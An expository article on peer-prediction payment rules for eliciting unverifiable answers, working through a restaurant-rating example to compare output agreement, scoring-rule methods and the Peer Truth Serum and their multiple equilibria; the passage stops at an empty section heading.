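# Peer prediction: weighting rewards by how common an answer is, and the problem of multiple equilibria

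## Paying for answers that nobody can check

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for collecting answers that nobody can check against the truth. The person or organisation collecting the answers, called "the centre" in the literature, asks several people the same question and pays each one based on how their answer compares with the others' answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser named the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004), with reviews of products, papers and proposals in mind. Economists and computer scientists have since added many variants, and Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of them in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024).

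Too few people give their opinions unpaid, because forming a view and writing it down takes time while the benefit goes to others. Those who do may want to be nice or may fear retaliation. Faltings, in *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, writes that product reviews come mainly from people who want to improve a product's reputation or vent their anger at it, and that the ratings cluster at the two ends of the scale. Surveys also get few responses because people receive so many requests for feedback, and those who respond may not resemble the rest. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) starts from this problem.

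A fixed fee brings in more answers but doesn't make them better, since people can collect it by clicking through a hundred questions without reading them. Waggoner and Chen (2013) point out in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that people lose nothing by answering honestly under a fixed fee. But they earn nothing extra for it, and working out what they really think takes effort. So the centre would like to pay for quality, which requires something to measure answers against.

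If the truth will later become known, the centre should base its payments on it. It can offer bets or apply a scoring rule (a formula that pays a forecaster according to the probability she gave to what then happened), so that each person's best answer doesn't depend on what anybody else says. Lehmann notes that even a small chance of a check is enough. For example, a centre that wants honest opinions on whether ten scientific findings would replicate could rerun one chosen at random and pay according to its result.

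People often have to pay for answers without checking them. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) mentions personal preferences, where there is no truth to find, and events in the far future, where the truth arrives too late to determine payment. A patient in a drug trial is the only one who knows which side effects she had. If a manager asks an employee for the chance that the firm goes bankrupt next quarter, he can pay her only if the firm survives, so she does best to answer "zero". With image labels and similar piecework, the truth may be accessible, but finding it costs as much as doing the work again, and *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) notes that this defeats the purpose of hiring a crowd. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) adds the examples of conference peer review and the human feedback that developers use to train language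 models.

In all these cases the centre has only the answers themselves, so it can only compare them with one another. This can still be useful, because people who answer the same question usually have related information. Deliberati's *Information Elicitation Mechanisms*, a non-mathematical introduction, uses the example of an urn of red and blue marbles. Each student draws one marble, looks at it in private and puts it back. A student who drew red has learned a little about the mix in the urn, and therefore a little about what the next student drew. Similarly, whether a person likes anchovies is weak evidence of whether others do.

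### Signals, reports and equilibria

A *respondent* is anyone who is paid for giving an answer. Her *signal* is what she privately observed or thinks, and her *report* is the answer she hands in. The two differ when she lies, and the centre sees only the report. Her *peer* is the other respondent whose report the centre uses to calculate her payment. The *prior* is the set of probabilities that everyone assigns to the possible signals before seeing their own. A respondent's *posterior* is the set of revised probabilities she holds after seeing her signal. In the urn example, the student who drew red has a somewhat higher posterior than prior probability that the next student drew red.

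Because each payment depends on somebody else's report, the respondents are playing a game. A strategy is a rule that turns signals into reports, such as "report what you saw" or "say yes whatever you saw". A *Bayes-Nash equilibrium*, or just equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one for each respondent, under which nobody can raise her expected payment by changing only her own strategy. ("Bayes" means that she calculates the expectation from her posterior.) The equilibrium is strict if any respondent who changed only her own strategy would lower her expected payment.

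In a *truthful equilibrium*, everyone reports honestly and nobody can gain by being the only one to change their report. In an *uninformative equilibrium*, reports don't depend on signals, so the centre learns nothing from them. The usual case is everyone giving the same fixed answer, but Waggoner and Chen also include respondents who answer at random, with probabilities that don't depend on what they saw.

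The theory usually assumes that respondents care only about their expected payment and share the same prior. Calling a pattern of answers an equilibrium means only that it would hold once everybody expected it, and people might never reach it.

### A restaurant with a good reputation

Miller and colleagues explained their method with a product that has two possible levels of quality and raters who each receive one of two signals. Diners rating a restaurant are another example. Suppose the restaurant is either good or bad, and everyone initially believes it is good with probability 0.7. A diner likes her meal with probability 0.9 if the restaurant is good and 0.4 if it is bad. Given the restaurant's quality, whether one diner likes her meal is independent of whether another does. The centre asks each diner whether she liked her meal.

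Diners who like their meal at a good restaurant make up 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of all diners, and those who like it at a bad one make up 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. In total, 75% of diners like their meal and 25% don't.

A diner who liked her meal now believes that the restaurant is good with probability 0.63 / 0.75 = 0.84, because good restaurants account for 0.63 of the 0.75 total probability of liking a meal. The chance that a peer liked the meal too is 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.4 = 0.756 + 0.064 = 0.82.

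The probability that the restaurant is good and the meal is bad is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The probability that both are bad is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the total probability of a bad meal is 0.25. A diner who disliked her meal therefore believes that the restaurant is good with probability 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28. For her, the chance that a peer liked their meal is 0.28 × 0.9 + 0.72 × 0.4 = 0.252 + 0.288 = 0.54.

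| The diner | Share of diners | Restaurant is good | Peer liked the meal | Peer disliked the meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| liked her meal | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| disliked her meal | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

In the lower row, the disappointed diner thinks that the restaurant is probably bad but that her peer probably liked the meal. These beliefs are consistent, because even a bad restaurant pleases four diners in ten and this one might still be good. Her bad meal still raises her estimate of the chance that her peer was disappointed, from 0.25 to 0.46.

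A modest number of honest reports would be enough for the centre to tell whether the restaurant was good or bad, because about 90% of diners would say "liked" if it were good and about 40% if it were bad.

### Paying for agreement

The simplest rule, usually called output agreement, pays a respondent a fixed sum, say a dollar, if her report matches her peer's, and nothing otherwise. Its best-known use is the ESP Game, which von Ahn and Dabbish put online in 2003 and described in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*. Two strangers see the same picture and type words until both have typed the same one. They then earn points, and the word becomes a label for the picture. In four months, 13,630 players produced almost 1.3 million labels.

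Suppose the restaurant uses this rule and all the other diners are honest. A diner who liked her meal matches with probability 0.82 if she says so. A diner who disliked hers matches with probability 0.46 if she admits it and 0.54 if she says "liked". If a match pays a dollar, lying earns her eight cents more on average. Honesty by everyone is therefore not an equilibrium, because the diners who disliked their meals gain by lying. Miller and colleagues give the example of an eBay seller with a stellar record, whose one unhappy customer still expects the next customer to be happy. Faltings gives the example of a passenger on a well-regarded airline whose plane arrived eight hours late and without his baggage.

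Paying a flat reward for agreement has a truthful equilibrium when every respondent, whatever she saw, thinks her own signal is the one her peer is most likely to have received. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, call such beliefs self-dominating and expect them where people observe the same thing, such as when two people count the customers in one restaurant at the same moment. For opinions about the food, with the liking rates above, the condition holds only when the prior probability of a good restaurant is between 0.1 and 0.6. At 0.7, a diner who disliked the food still thinks her peer probably liked it, so she expects to earn more by saying that she liked it too.

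A centre could instead pay for matching the majority of the other respondents, a variant that *Learning to Incentivize* treats separately. If the others are all honest and there are one, three or five of them, the disappointed diner still does better by lying. With seven, the chance that most of them disliked their meals reaches 0.51, and honesty becomes slightly better. In a very large crowd, that chance approaches 0.72, her probability that the restaurant is bad. But this only works because a bad restaurant disappoints most of its customers. If it pleased 55% of them, the majority of a large honest crowd would report "liked" whether the restaurant was good or bad, and the disappointed diner would again do better by lying.

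Rules that reward voting with the majority now decide disputes over real money. On Kleros, a blockchain platform for arbitration, jurors stake cryptocurrency on their votes, and those in the minority lose part of their stake to the majority. Polymarket, a large prediction market, sends contested contracts to a protocol called UMA, where holders of a token vote on the outcome. Hochgürtel (2026), in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, objects that such voters have reason to ask what the majority will decide instead of what is correct. Kleros replies that the honest and fair outcome is also the best guess of what the majority will choose. That holds if most voters are looking for that outcome and can easily find it. But disputes with a plain answer tend to be settled before anyone votes, and a prejudice that most voters share would coordinate their votes just as well. The objection concerns incentives,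 and Hochgürtel doesn't count how often jurors vote against their own reading of a case.

There is some evidence of how people play the ESP Game. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx" if she doubts that her partner will recognise the species. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, found that players chose "building" over "terraced house", and wrote a program that guessed from a picture's existing labels without using the picture itself. It matched its human partner on 69% of 1,335 images, and on 81% of those with at least one earlier label. Harris (2020), in *ClueMeIn*, compared labels from a copy of the ESP Game with labels from a game that gives more points for unusual clues. People asked to pick out the right image from its labels succeeded 68.0% of the time with the ESP labels and 88.7% with the others. The experiment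 was small, and Harris's players also had to single out one picture among several similar ones, so it is hard to attribute the gap to the scoring alone.

Rewarding agreement is still useful for some questions. Waggoner and Chen show that it can elicit the correct answer according to what the players know in common, which is enough for a question like "is there a dog in this picture?". But the diners have only the restaurant's reputation in common, which the centre already knew.

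### When everyone says "liked"

Suppose now that every diner says "liked" regardless of her meal. Every pair of reports matches, and everyone earns the full dollar, the most that the rule can pay. A diner who says "disliked" instead earns nothing. This is therefore a strict equilibrium, but the reports give no information about the meals. Everyone saying "disliked" is another such equilibrium. Honest diners would match with probability 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.73, so even if the centre could make everyone report honestly, they would earn 27 cents less per report than if they all gave the same answer, which they could do without eating the meal.

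Von Ahn and Dabbish recognized that a large group of players could agree to type "a" for every image in their game. To prevent this, they paired players at random, planned to insert recordings of earlier games if matches suddenly came too fast, and barred words that had already produced a match on the same image. Faltings points out that barring words can exclude the correct label.

Waggoner and Chen prove that every payment rule with a finite list of possible answers has an uninformative equilibrium, not just flat agreement. If respondents have seen nothing and pick answers to earn as much as they can, their game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, though they may randomise in it. This remains an equilibrium when respondents do receive signals. As long as the others ignore theirs, a respondent can't use her own signal to predict the reports that will decide her payment, so she loses nothing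 by ignoring it too.

That leaves two problems, which *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) names as the main obstacles to using peer prediction in practice. One is to make honesty an equilibrium without the centre having to know too much. The disappointed diner's 0.46 is low but well above the 0.25 she started from, and a rule can reward that rise, for instance by paying more for a match on the rarer answer or by scoring the forecast that her answer implies. Such a rule requires figures like those in the table, which a real centre seldom has. The centre can do without such knowledge entirely only if it makes assumptions about the respondents' information. Waggoner and Chen's argument for this considers a single expert among people who have seen nothing. The others' reports can't vary with what the expert saw, so if the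 payment formula takes no account of who knows what, the same report pays her best whatever she saw, and she never has a strict incentive to be honest.

The other problem is that any rule with a truthful equilibrium will also have others. Some are uninformative, and under certain rules there is one in which everybody reports the opposite of what they saw. Several of these equilibria pay at least as much as honesty does.

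## The original peer-prediction method: scoring the forecast an answer implies

Under flat agreement, a diner who says "disliked" is paid only if her peer says the same, which she thinks unlikely even if her own meal was bad. In Miller and colleagues' method, the centre instead treats her answer as a forecast of her peer's answer and pays her according to how accurate the forecast is. If she says "disliked", the forecast gives a 0.54 probability that her peer says "liked", which is what a diner who disliked her meal expects from an honest peer.

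### Paying for a forecast

A scoring rule S(q, x) gives the payment to a forecaster who announced the probabilities q when the outcome was x. It is *strictly proper* if a forecaster whose beliefs are p expects to earn more by announcing p than by announcing anything else. That is, her expected payment Σ p(x) S(q, x), summed over the possible outcomes, has its only maximum at q = p.

Some natural formulas fail this test. Suppose a forecaster earns, in dollars, the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she thinks the chance of rain is 0.7 and says so, she expects to earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 dollars. If she claims to be certain of rain, she expects to earn 0.70 dollars, so she does better by exaggerating.

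The logarithmic rule, S(q, x) = ln q(x), is strictly proper. The proof uses the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, which is an equality only at t = 1. If a forecaster who believes p announces q instead, her expected score changes by Σ p(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)). This is at most Σ p(x)(q(x)/p(x) − 1) = Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) = 0, with equality only if q = p.

Logarithmic scores are never positive, but the rule remains strictly proper if the centre adds a constant to all of them or multiplies them all by a positive number. Miller and colleagues also discuss quadratic and spherical rules, and their method works with any strictly proper rule.

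### From an answer to a forecast

Each respondent reports a signal and nothing else. The centre then uses the prior and Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each signal is for her peer, given the signal she reported. Finally, it scores this forecast against what the peer actually reported. For the restaurant, the logarithmic rule gives these scores:

| The diner's report | Forecast that the peer says "liked" | Score if the peer says "liked" | Score if the peer says "disliked" |
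|---|---|---|---|
| "liked" | 0.82 | −0.20 | −1.71 |
| "disliked" | 0.54 | −0.62 | −0.78 |

Suppose the other diners are honest. A diner who disliked her meal expects a score of 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.78) = −0.69 if she admits it and −0.90 if she says "liked". A diner who liked her meal expects −0.47 if she is honest and −0.65 if she lies. Both do best by being honest, and the average score for honesty across all diners is −0.53.

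A diner should say "liked" if her belief that her peer will say it is above a certain threshold. Under flat agreement, the threshold is 0.5. Both kinds of diner are above it, at 0.82 and 0.54, so both say "liked". With the scores in the table, the threshold is about 0.69, so only the diners at 0.82 say "liked". *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) proves that with two positively correlated signals, every strictly proper rule puts the threshold between the two beliefs.

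### Why honesty is an equilibrium

To prove this in general, suppose all other respondents are honest, and consider one who received signal s. Let g(x | s) be the probability she now gives to her peer having received signal x. Because the peer is honest, this is also the probability that the peer reports x. If she reports r, the centre scores the forecast g(· | r), so her expected payment is Σ g(x | s) S(g(· | r), x). Since the scoring rule is strictly proper, she earns most when the forecast matches her beliefs, as it does if she reports s. If no two signals imply the same forecast, every lie lowers her expected payment, so honesty by everyone is a strict equilibrium.

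The condition that different signals lead to different forecasts is called *stochastic relevance*. Miller and colleagues show that it fails only by coincidence. In the restaurant example, it would fail only if good and bad restaurants pleased diners equally often, or if everyone already knew whether this one was good or bad.

With more detailed questions, the condition can hold too weakly to be much use. Suppose the centre asks disappointed diners whether their soup was cold or too salty, and bad restaurants serve each kind three times as often as good ones. Both complaints then imply the same forecast, so a diner who ticks the wrong one loses nothing. If the ratios differ slightly, the condition holds, but she still loses very little by ticking the wrong one.

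Reviews often arrive one at a time, and the centre can then score each one against the next and update its prior as it goes. But no review follows the last one, so the last reviewer has no incentive to be honest. That removes the incentive for the reviewer before her, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues avoid this by collecting the last few reports simultaneously and scoring them against one another in a ring.

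### The same answer from everyone

If all diners say "liked" whatever they ate, each scores −0.20, and anyone who said "disliked" instead would score −0.62. If all of them say "disliked", each scores −0.78, and anyone who switched to "liked" would score −1.71. Both patterns are therefore strict equilibria, as honesty is. Honesty scores higher than everyone saying "disliked" but much lower than everyone saying "liked". The quadratic rule ranks them in the same order, with 0.94 for everyone saying "liked", 0.65 for honesty and 0.42 for everyone saying "disliked".

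Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, explain that when everyone gives a fixed answer regardless of their experience, each answer predicts the others perfectly. Honest reports can't do this, because even a good product sometimes disappoints. They cite their own earlier proof that, with two possible answers and one peer per respondent, every rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also creates at least one lying equilibrium that pays more.

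The threshold lies between the two honest beliefs, so a respondent who is certain what her peer will say does best to say the same. It is therefore an equilibrium for everyone to give the same fixed answer, whichever answer that is. For either report by the peer, a match also pays more than a mismatch. Honest respondents sometimes mismatch, so their average payment must be below the higher of the two payments for a match. Everyone receives that higher payment in one of the uninformative equilibria.

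In other equilibria, respondents randomise. Kong and colleagues count between seven and nine equilibria in total for two positively correlated signals, and the restaurant example has seven. In one of them, disappointed diners are honest and satisfied diners say "liked" only 84% of the time. The restaurant example has no *relabelling equilibrium*, in which everyone swaps the two answers. If the others swapped, a disappointed diner would expect her peer to say "liked" with probability 0.46, which is below the threshold, so she would say "disliked" instead of swapping. Swapping can be an equilibrium when the two answers are about equally common.

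### Effort and budget

So far the diners have received their signals without effort. Suppose that judging the meal and reporting on it takes a diner a dollar's worth of effort. If she makes no effort, she still knows that 75% of diners like their meals. This is above the threshold, so she would say "liked" and expect a score of −0.58. If she makes the effort and reports honestly, she expects −0.53, only 0.05 points more.

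Miller and colleagues solve this by multiplying all the scores by a large enough number. They prove that some multiple always makes effort worthwhile, provided everyone else makes the effort and answers honestly. Scaling up the scores can also outweigh an outside interest of known size, such as when a restaurant owner's friend wants to praise the food.

In the restaurant example, each point would have to be worth about $19.40. If the centre adds a constant so that nobody has to pay, an honest diner receives about $23 on average for a dollar's worth of effort. If everyone says "liked" without making that effort, they receive about $29 each. Rewarding attention can be this expensive when a guess from reputation is nearly as good. The logarithmic rule isn't the cheapest choice, though, and Jurca and Faltings describe how to compute smaller payments by optimisation.

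The centre can avoid this bill by making the respondents pay each other. *Eliciting Honest Feedback in Electronic Markets* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2002) gives an early version of this idea. With at least three respondents, each receives her own score and pays the score of someone else, whom the centre chooses so that she isn't that person's peer. The payments then sum to zero, and her incentives stay the same because her report doesn't affect what she pays.

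Respondents who are equally well informed also gain zero on average, which doesn't compensate them for their effort. Miller and colleagues suggest collecting deposits or entry fees to stop people from leaving when they owe money. On some websites, the scores could be reputation points.

They also note that with a balanced budget, the respondents can't all gain by colluding. If everyone says "liked", they earn nothing, the same as if everyone were honest. But this is still an equilibrium, and it saves everyone the effort of answering honestly.

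### Would people settle on honesty?

Miller and colleagues expected honesty to prevail anyway. According to *Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, Miller's team argued that the truthful equilibrium is probably focal because respondents have limited communication and ethical preferences. "Focal" here means that the equilibrium stands out, so people arrive at it without coordinating. Kong and colleagues instead call an equilibrium focal if it pays strictly more than any other. Honesty at the restaurant isn't focal in that sense, but they show that redesigned scoring rules, together with a penalty for unanimous answers, can often make it so.

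The diners hardly need to talk to agree on a false answer, because anyone who sees the table of scores can find the highest one, and at a restaurant with a good reputation, "liked" is the obvious choice. Still, agreeing is harder for strangers who can't talk to each other, and the centre can make it harder still by picking the peers at random after the reports are in. Miller and colleagues also suggest looking for suspicious patterns and having an outside expert check the product.

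Ethical preferences help only if enough people have them. Suppose some diners are always honest and the rest always say "liked". A disappointed diner who cares only about money does best to be honest if at least 67% of the others are. If fewer are, the chance that her peer says "liked" rises above 0.69, and she does better to say it too. If all the others say "liked", honesty earns her 0.42 points less, or about $8 less at the rate needed to pay for a dollar of effort. So diners who expect most others to be honest have reason to be honest too, but a few scrupulous diners can't create that expectation. Gao and colleagues see little theoretical or empirical support for the original conjecture, and honesty didn't prevail in their experiment.

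### What the centre and the respondents must know

To calculate the forecasts, the centre needs the prior probability of each quality level and the probability of each signal at each quality level.

The respondents must believe the same numbers and know nothing else that would help them predict their peers. Their signals must also be independent given the quality, and the quality must be the same for all of them. They don't have to calculate anything, but they must trust the centre to calculate correctly and expect the others to be honest.

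A diner still does best by answering honestly if her prior differs slightly from the centre's. Suppose the centre puts the prior probability that the restaurant is good at 0.7, and she agrees with the centre about everything else. Honesty is best for her as long as her own prior is between about 0.38 and 0.89. If a friend's praise had raised it to 0.95, then even after a bad meal she would put the chance that her peer liked the meal at 0.78, and she would say "liked".

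Miller and colleagues propose letting respondents report such private beliefs as well, preferably before they try the product, so that the experience doesn't influence those beliefs. If tastes differ, the centre also has to model the types of respondent. They give the example of an economist on a grant panel who knows some computer science and can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the centre asks only for her own opinion, she may misreport it to bring the forecast it implies closer to what she expects from them. Miller and colleagues suggest asking her to rate the proposal separately from the standpoint of each discipline.

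A site with a long history can estimate the numbers from old ratings. It could, for instance, sort past products into nine groups, from those that 10% of users liked to those that 90% liked, and use the share of products in each group as the prior. This assumes the old ratings were honest. If disappointed customers kept quiet, the centre would overestimate how common satisfaction is and score new reports against the wrong forecasts. A new kind of product has no history to use. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, call the method's dependence on a common prior a significant obstacle to applying it.

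## Dividing the reward by the known frequency of the answer

Miller and colleagues' centre needs the diners' full table of beliefs to turn an answer into a forecast. A simpler rule uses only the frequencies of the answers. If a respondent and her peer both report x, the centre pays her 1/R(x), where R(x) is the known or published frequency of x among the reports. If their reports differ, she gets nothing. This *frequency-weighted payment* is flat agreement with each reward divided by the matched answer's frequency.

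At the restaurant, R is 0.75 for "liked" and 0.25 for "disliked". In dollars, a match on "liked" pays 1/0.75 = 1.33 and a match on "disliked" pays 1/0.25 = 4. If the other diners are honest, a diner can expect the following:

| The diner | If she says "liked" | If she says "disliked" |
|---|---|---|
| liked her meal | 0.82 × 1.33 = 1.09 | 0.18 × 4 = 0.72 |
| disliked her meal | 0.54 × 1.33 = 0.72 | 0.46 × 4 = 1.84 |

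Both kinds of diner do best by answering honestly. The disappointed diner is still more likely to match by saying "liked", but a match on "disliked" earns three times the reward, which more than makes up for the lower chance.

A diner who reports without eating expects 0.75 × 1.33 = 1 if she says "liked" and 0.25 × 4 = 1 if she says "disliked", so the restaurant's reputation no longer favours either answer. Honest diners average 1.28. To cover $1 of effort, the centre has to multiply all payments by about 3.6, which gives an honest diner about $4.57 on average, compared with about $23 under the logarithmic rule.

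### From online polls to the Peer Truth Serum

Jurca and Faltings (2008) first proposed the idea in *Incentives for Expressing Opinions in Online Polls*, for yes-or-no polls that show a running result. If R is the share of "yes" so far, a match on "yes" pays c(1 − R) and a match on "no" pays cR, where c is a constant. In the restaurant example, this gives 0.25c for "liked" and 0.75c for "disliked". The ratio is again one to three, so the incentives are the same as with 1.33 and 4.

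In *Incentives for Answering Hypothetical Questions* (2011), they extended the idea to any number of answers, paying 1/R(x). They had in mind questions such as whether a country would suffer a famine if its harvest failed twice in a row. Witkowski studied the case in which R is the respondents' prior and called it the "1/prior mechanism".

Faltings and colleagues call the general rule the *Peer Truth Serum*. It pays C/R(x) for a match on x, plus an amount that may depend on the peer's report but not on the respondent's own. C may depend on R, so the centre can keep payments within bounds. With C = 1, a match on an answer that one respondent in a hundred gives would pay $100. If the centre instead sets C to the frequency of the rarest answer, a match on that answer pays $1 and a match on a more common answer pays less.

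These are all *minimal mechanisms*, which ask each respondent only for an answer, with no forecast of what others will say. Frongillo and Witkowski prove in *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction* that every truthful minimal mechanism is equivalent to Miller and colleagues' method with some scoring rule. Frequency-weighted payment therefore also scores an implied forecast, although the centre never has to calculate it.

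With two answers, a respondent does best to report the one whose probability she puts above its published frequency. A diner should therefore say "liked" if she thinks her peer will say it with probability above 0.75, whereas the threshold under the logarithmic rule was about 0.69. If a diner suspects that her taste is unusual, a bad meal might lower her estimate only from 0.75 to 0.72. She would then say "liked" under the logarithmic rule but "disliked" under frequency-weighted payment. The reason to divide by exactly R is that if the centre doesn't know how strongly each diner reacts to her meal, the only safe threshold is her estimate before eating.

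Faltings and colleagues prove a general version of this. Someone who knows only R must expect the same payment for every answer. Otherwise, a respondent whose signal barely changed her beliefs would do best to report whichever answer pays an uninformed guesser most. They also show that, with three or more possible answers, the payment for a mismatch can't depend on which answer she gave. That leaves a bonus for matching, which must equal C/R(x) because the bonus multiplied by R(x) has to be the same for every x. No other rule works for all respondents who meet the condition described below.

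The same formula follows from treating R as a forecast that the centre wants to improve. Suppose each new report of x moves R a small step ε towards x, so that R(x) rises by ε(1 − R(x)) and every other frequency shrinks by the factor 1 − ε. The centre uses the logarithmic rule to score the new R against the peer's report. If the peer also reported x, the score rises by about ε(1/R(x) − 1). If not, it falls by about ε. Up to scale and an additive constant, a reward of 1/R(x) for matching the peer therefore equals the improvement that the respondent's report made to the published forecast.

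### When an answer predicts itself

Suppose that R equals the prior and the other respondents are honest. Write Pr(y) for the prior probability that a peer saw y, and Pr(y | o) for the probability that a respondent assigns to it after seeing o herself. If she reports y, she expects Pr(y | o)/Pr(y). Honesty is therefore strictly best if, for every other answer y,

Pr(o | o)/Pr(o) > Pr(y | o)/Pr(y).

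Faltings and colleagues call this the *self-predicting condition*. Seeing an answer has to raise the respondent's estimate of that answer by a larger factor than it raises any other, but that answer doesn't have to become the most likely one. For example, a bad meal multiplies a diner's estimate for "disliked" by 1.84 and her estimate for "liked" by 0.72, but she still thinks "liked" is more likely.

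Respondents may react differently to the same signal, as long as each meets the condition. One disappointed diner can put the chance that a peer was disappointed at 0.30 and another can put it at 0.60, and both will answer honestly. In Miller and colleagues' method, the centre calculates a single posterior for everyone who gives the same answer, which assumes that they all share the same beliefs about their peers. Faltings and colleagues say they know of no setting where that assumption is reasonable.

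With two possible answers, the condition holds whenever seeing an answer makes it more likely that a peer saw it too, because the other answer must then become less likely. With three or more answers, the condition can fail for ordinary questions. *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum* (Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, 2016) uses Bayes' rule to restate the condition as a requirement that a respondent be more likely to see o when her peer saw o than when her peer saw any other answer.

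Suppose the centre asks diners whether their meal was bland, spoiled or fine, and the kitchen is equally likely to be careless or competent:

| Meal | Careless kitchen | Competent kitchen | Prior | After a bland meal | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bland | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.333 | 1.11 |
| spoiled | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.073 | 1.22 |
| fine | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.593 | 0.93 |

A bland meal raises the probability of a careless kitchen from 1/2 to 2/3. Careless kitchens serve bland food twice as often as competent ones, but they serve spoiled food five times as often, so the diner's estimate for "spoiled" rises by a larger factor than her estimate for "bland". If the others are honest, she expects a reward of 1.11 for reporting "bland" and 1.22 for reporting "spoiled", so she reports "spoiled".

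Once other diners expect this, even a diner with a fine meal does better by saying "spoiled". She thinks her peer will say "spoiled" with probability 0.33, because both bland and spoiled meals now lead to that report. The published frequency is still 0.06, so she expects 5.49 for saying "spoiled" and only 1.05 for saying "fine". With R fixed, everyone ends up reporting "spoiled" and receives 16.67.

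Faltings and colleagues also use the quadratic scoring rule to derive a version that pays 2 − 2R(x) for a match and −2R(x) for a mismatch. For a diner to be honest under this version, the meal must raise the probability of the true answer by the largest difference instead of the largest factor. The diner with the bland meal is now honest, since that meal raises "bland" by 0.033 and "spoiled" by 0.013. But a spoiled meal raises "bland" by 0.067 and "spoiled" by only 0.027, so the diner who gets one now lies. Miller and colleagues' method would make all three kinds of diner honest, because the centre would use the whole table.

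### When the published frequency is wrong

The centre may not know R exactly, but at the restaurant honesty is an equilibrium as long as the centre sets R("disliked") between 0.18 and 0.46. A diner says "disliked" if she thinks the chance that her peer will say it is higher than R("disliked"), and that chance is 0.46 for a disappointed diner and 0.18 for a satisfied one. If the centre set R("disliked") to 0.5, a disappointed diner would expect 0.92 for being honest and 1.08 for saying "liked". If the centre set it to 0.1, a satisfied diner would expect 0.91 for being honest and 1.80 for saying "disliked".

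Faltings and colleagues give a bound for any number of answers. Suppose that seeing an answer always multiplies its own probability by a factor at least 1 + δ times the factor for any other answer. Honesty is then an equilibrium if every published frequency is within a proportion δ/(2 + δ) of the prior. For the diners, this allows an error of about 21%, so R("disliked") can be between 0.20 and 0.30. The true range is much wider, but both ranges shrink if a respondent can infer little about her peer from her own signal.

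No minimal mechanism can do without R and still make honesty a strict equilibrium for every prior. Jurca and Faltings prove this in their 2011 paper for the case where the centre doesn't know which prior the respondents hold. Their proof constructs two populations whose members can reach the same beliefs from different experiences.

Suppose one group of diners starts with beliefs as if they had seen three people like a restaurant and three dislike it, and another group starts as if they had seen four like it and two dislike it. A diner from the first group who likes her meal and a diner from the second group who dislikes hers both now have a tally of four to three. Both put the chance that their peer liked the meal at 4/7, so under any payment formula they expect the same amount for the same report. If reporting "liked" gives the first diner a strictly higher expected payment than reporting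 "disliked", it does the same for the second diner, so she lies about her meal.

Knowing R helps because the two groups have different priors. With R("liked") = 0.50, both diners say "liked", the honest answer in the first group. With R("liked") = 0.67, both say "disliked", the honest answer in the second.

#### Helpful reporting

Jurca and Faltings respond by requiring something weaker than honesty. Suppose the centre publishes R and updates it with every batch of reports. Respondents follow a *helpful* strategy if they are honest when R is close to their prior, and otherwise never falsely report an answer whose frequency in R is already higher than in their prior. Any false reports then move R towards their prior.

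Suppose the centre knows nothing about the restaurant and starts with 50 imaginary reports of each kind. R("disliked") is then 0.5, which is above 0.46, so both satisfied and disappointed diners say "liked". After nine such reports, R("disliked") falls to 50/109, just under 0.46, and honesty becomes an equilibrium. If R("disliked") had started below 0.18, all diners would have said "disliked" until it rose above that value.

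With more possible answers, respondents may have to guess which false answer the others will choose. In one of Jurca and Faltings's examples, the prior is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for answers a, b and c, while the published frequencies start at a third each, so a and b are both underreported. Everyone reporting a is an equilibrium, and so is everyone reporting b. Faltings and colleagues note that false reports tend to converge on a single answer. Once some people switch to an answer, it becomes a more likely match, so the others switch too.

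Jurca and Faltings claim that R nevertheless converges to the true frequencies. False reports bring R close to the prior, honest reports follow, and later respondents revise their beliefs based on those honest reports. If R drifts outside the honest range again, more false reports bring it back.

Faltings and colleagues prove convergence for respondents who share a prior, meet the self-predicting condition and don't collude. They also require the prior to be *informed*, which means that whenever it differs from R, the truth differs from R in the same direction. Suppose the restaurant is bad and R("disliked") is correctly 0.6, but the diners dismiss the published figure as the work of a competitor and still believe that only a quarter of customers are disappointed. They will all say "liked" and push R away from the truth. The centre can't detect this because it doesn't know whether R or the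 diners' prior is closer to the truth, and Faltings and colleagues show that no other minimal mechanism avoids the problem.

If respondents hold different priors, convergence can still work with two answers, as long as every prior is informed and the signals are positively correlated. With three or more answers, Faltings and colleagues construct cases where it fails under any rule.

Even when R converges, most of the reports behind it may be uninformative. Suppose ten honest reports come in, nine of them "liked", and the centre publishes R("liked") = 0.9. Everyone is now almost certain that the restaurant is good, so a diner's estimate of the probability that her peer liked his meal falls only to 0.8948 after a bad meal and rises only to 0.8996 after a good one. Honest reporting is best for every diner only if R lies between these two numbers, and 0.9 is slightly too high. If the next diner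 reports "disliked", R falls to 0.82, which is far too low. From then on, most diners do best to report whichever answer R understates, whatever they thought of their meal.

R would stay near 0.9, which is right for a good restaurant. But a centre that wanted to know whether each meal was good, or whether the cook had since left, would learn little from these reports. Jurca and Faltings acknowledge that honest reports may arrive only once every few rounds and their poll converges more slowly than an unpaid poll of honest people.

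### The rarest answer pays the most

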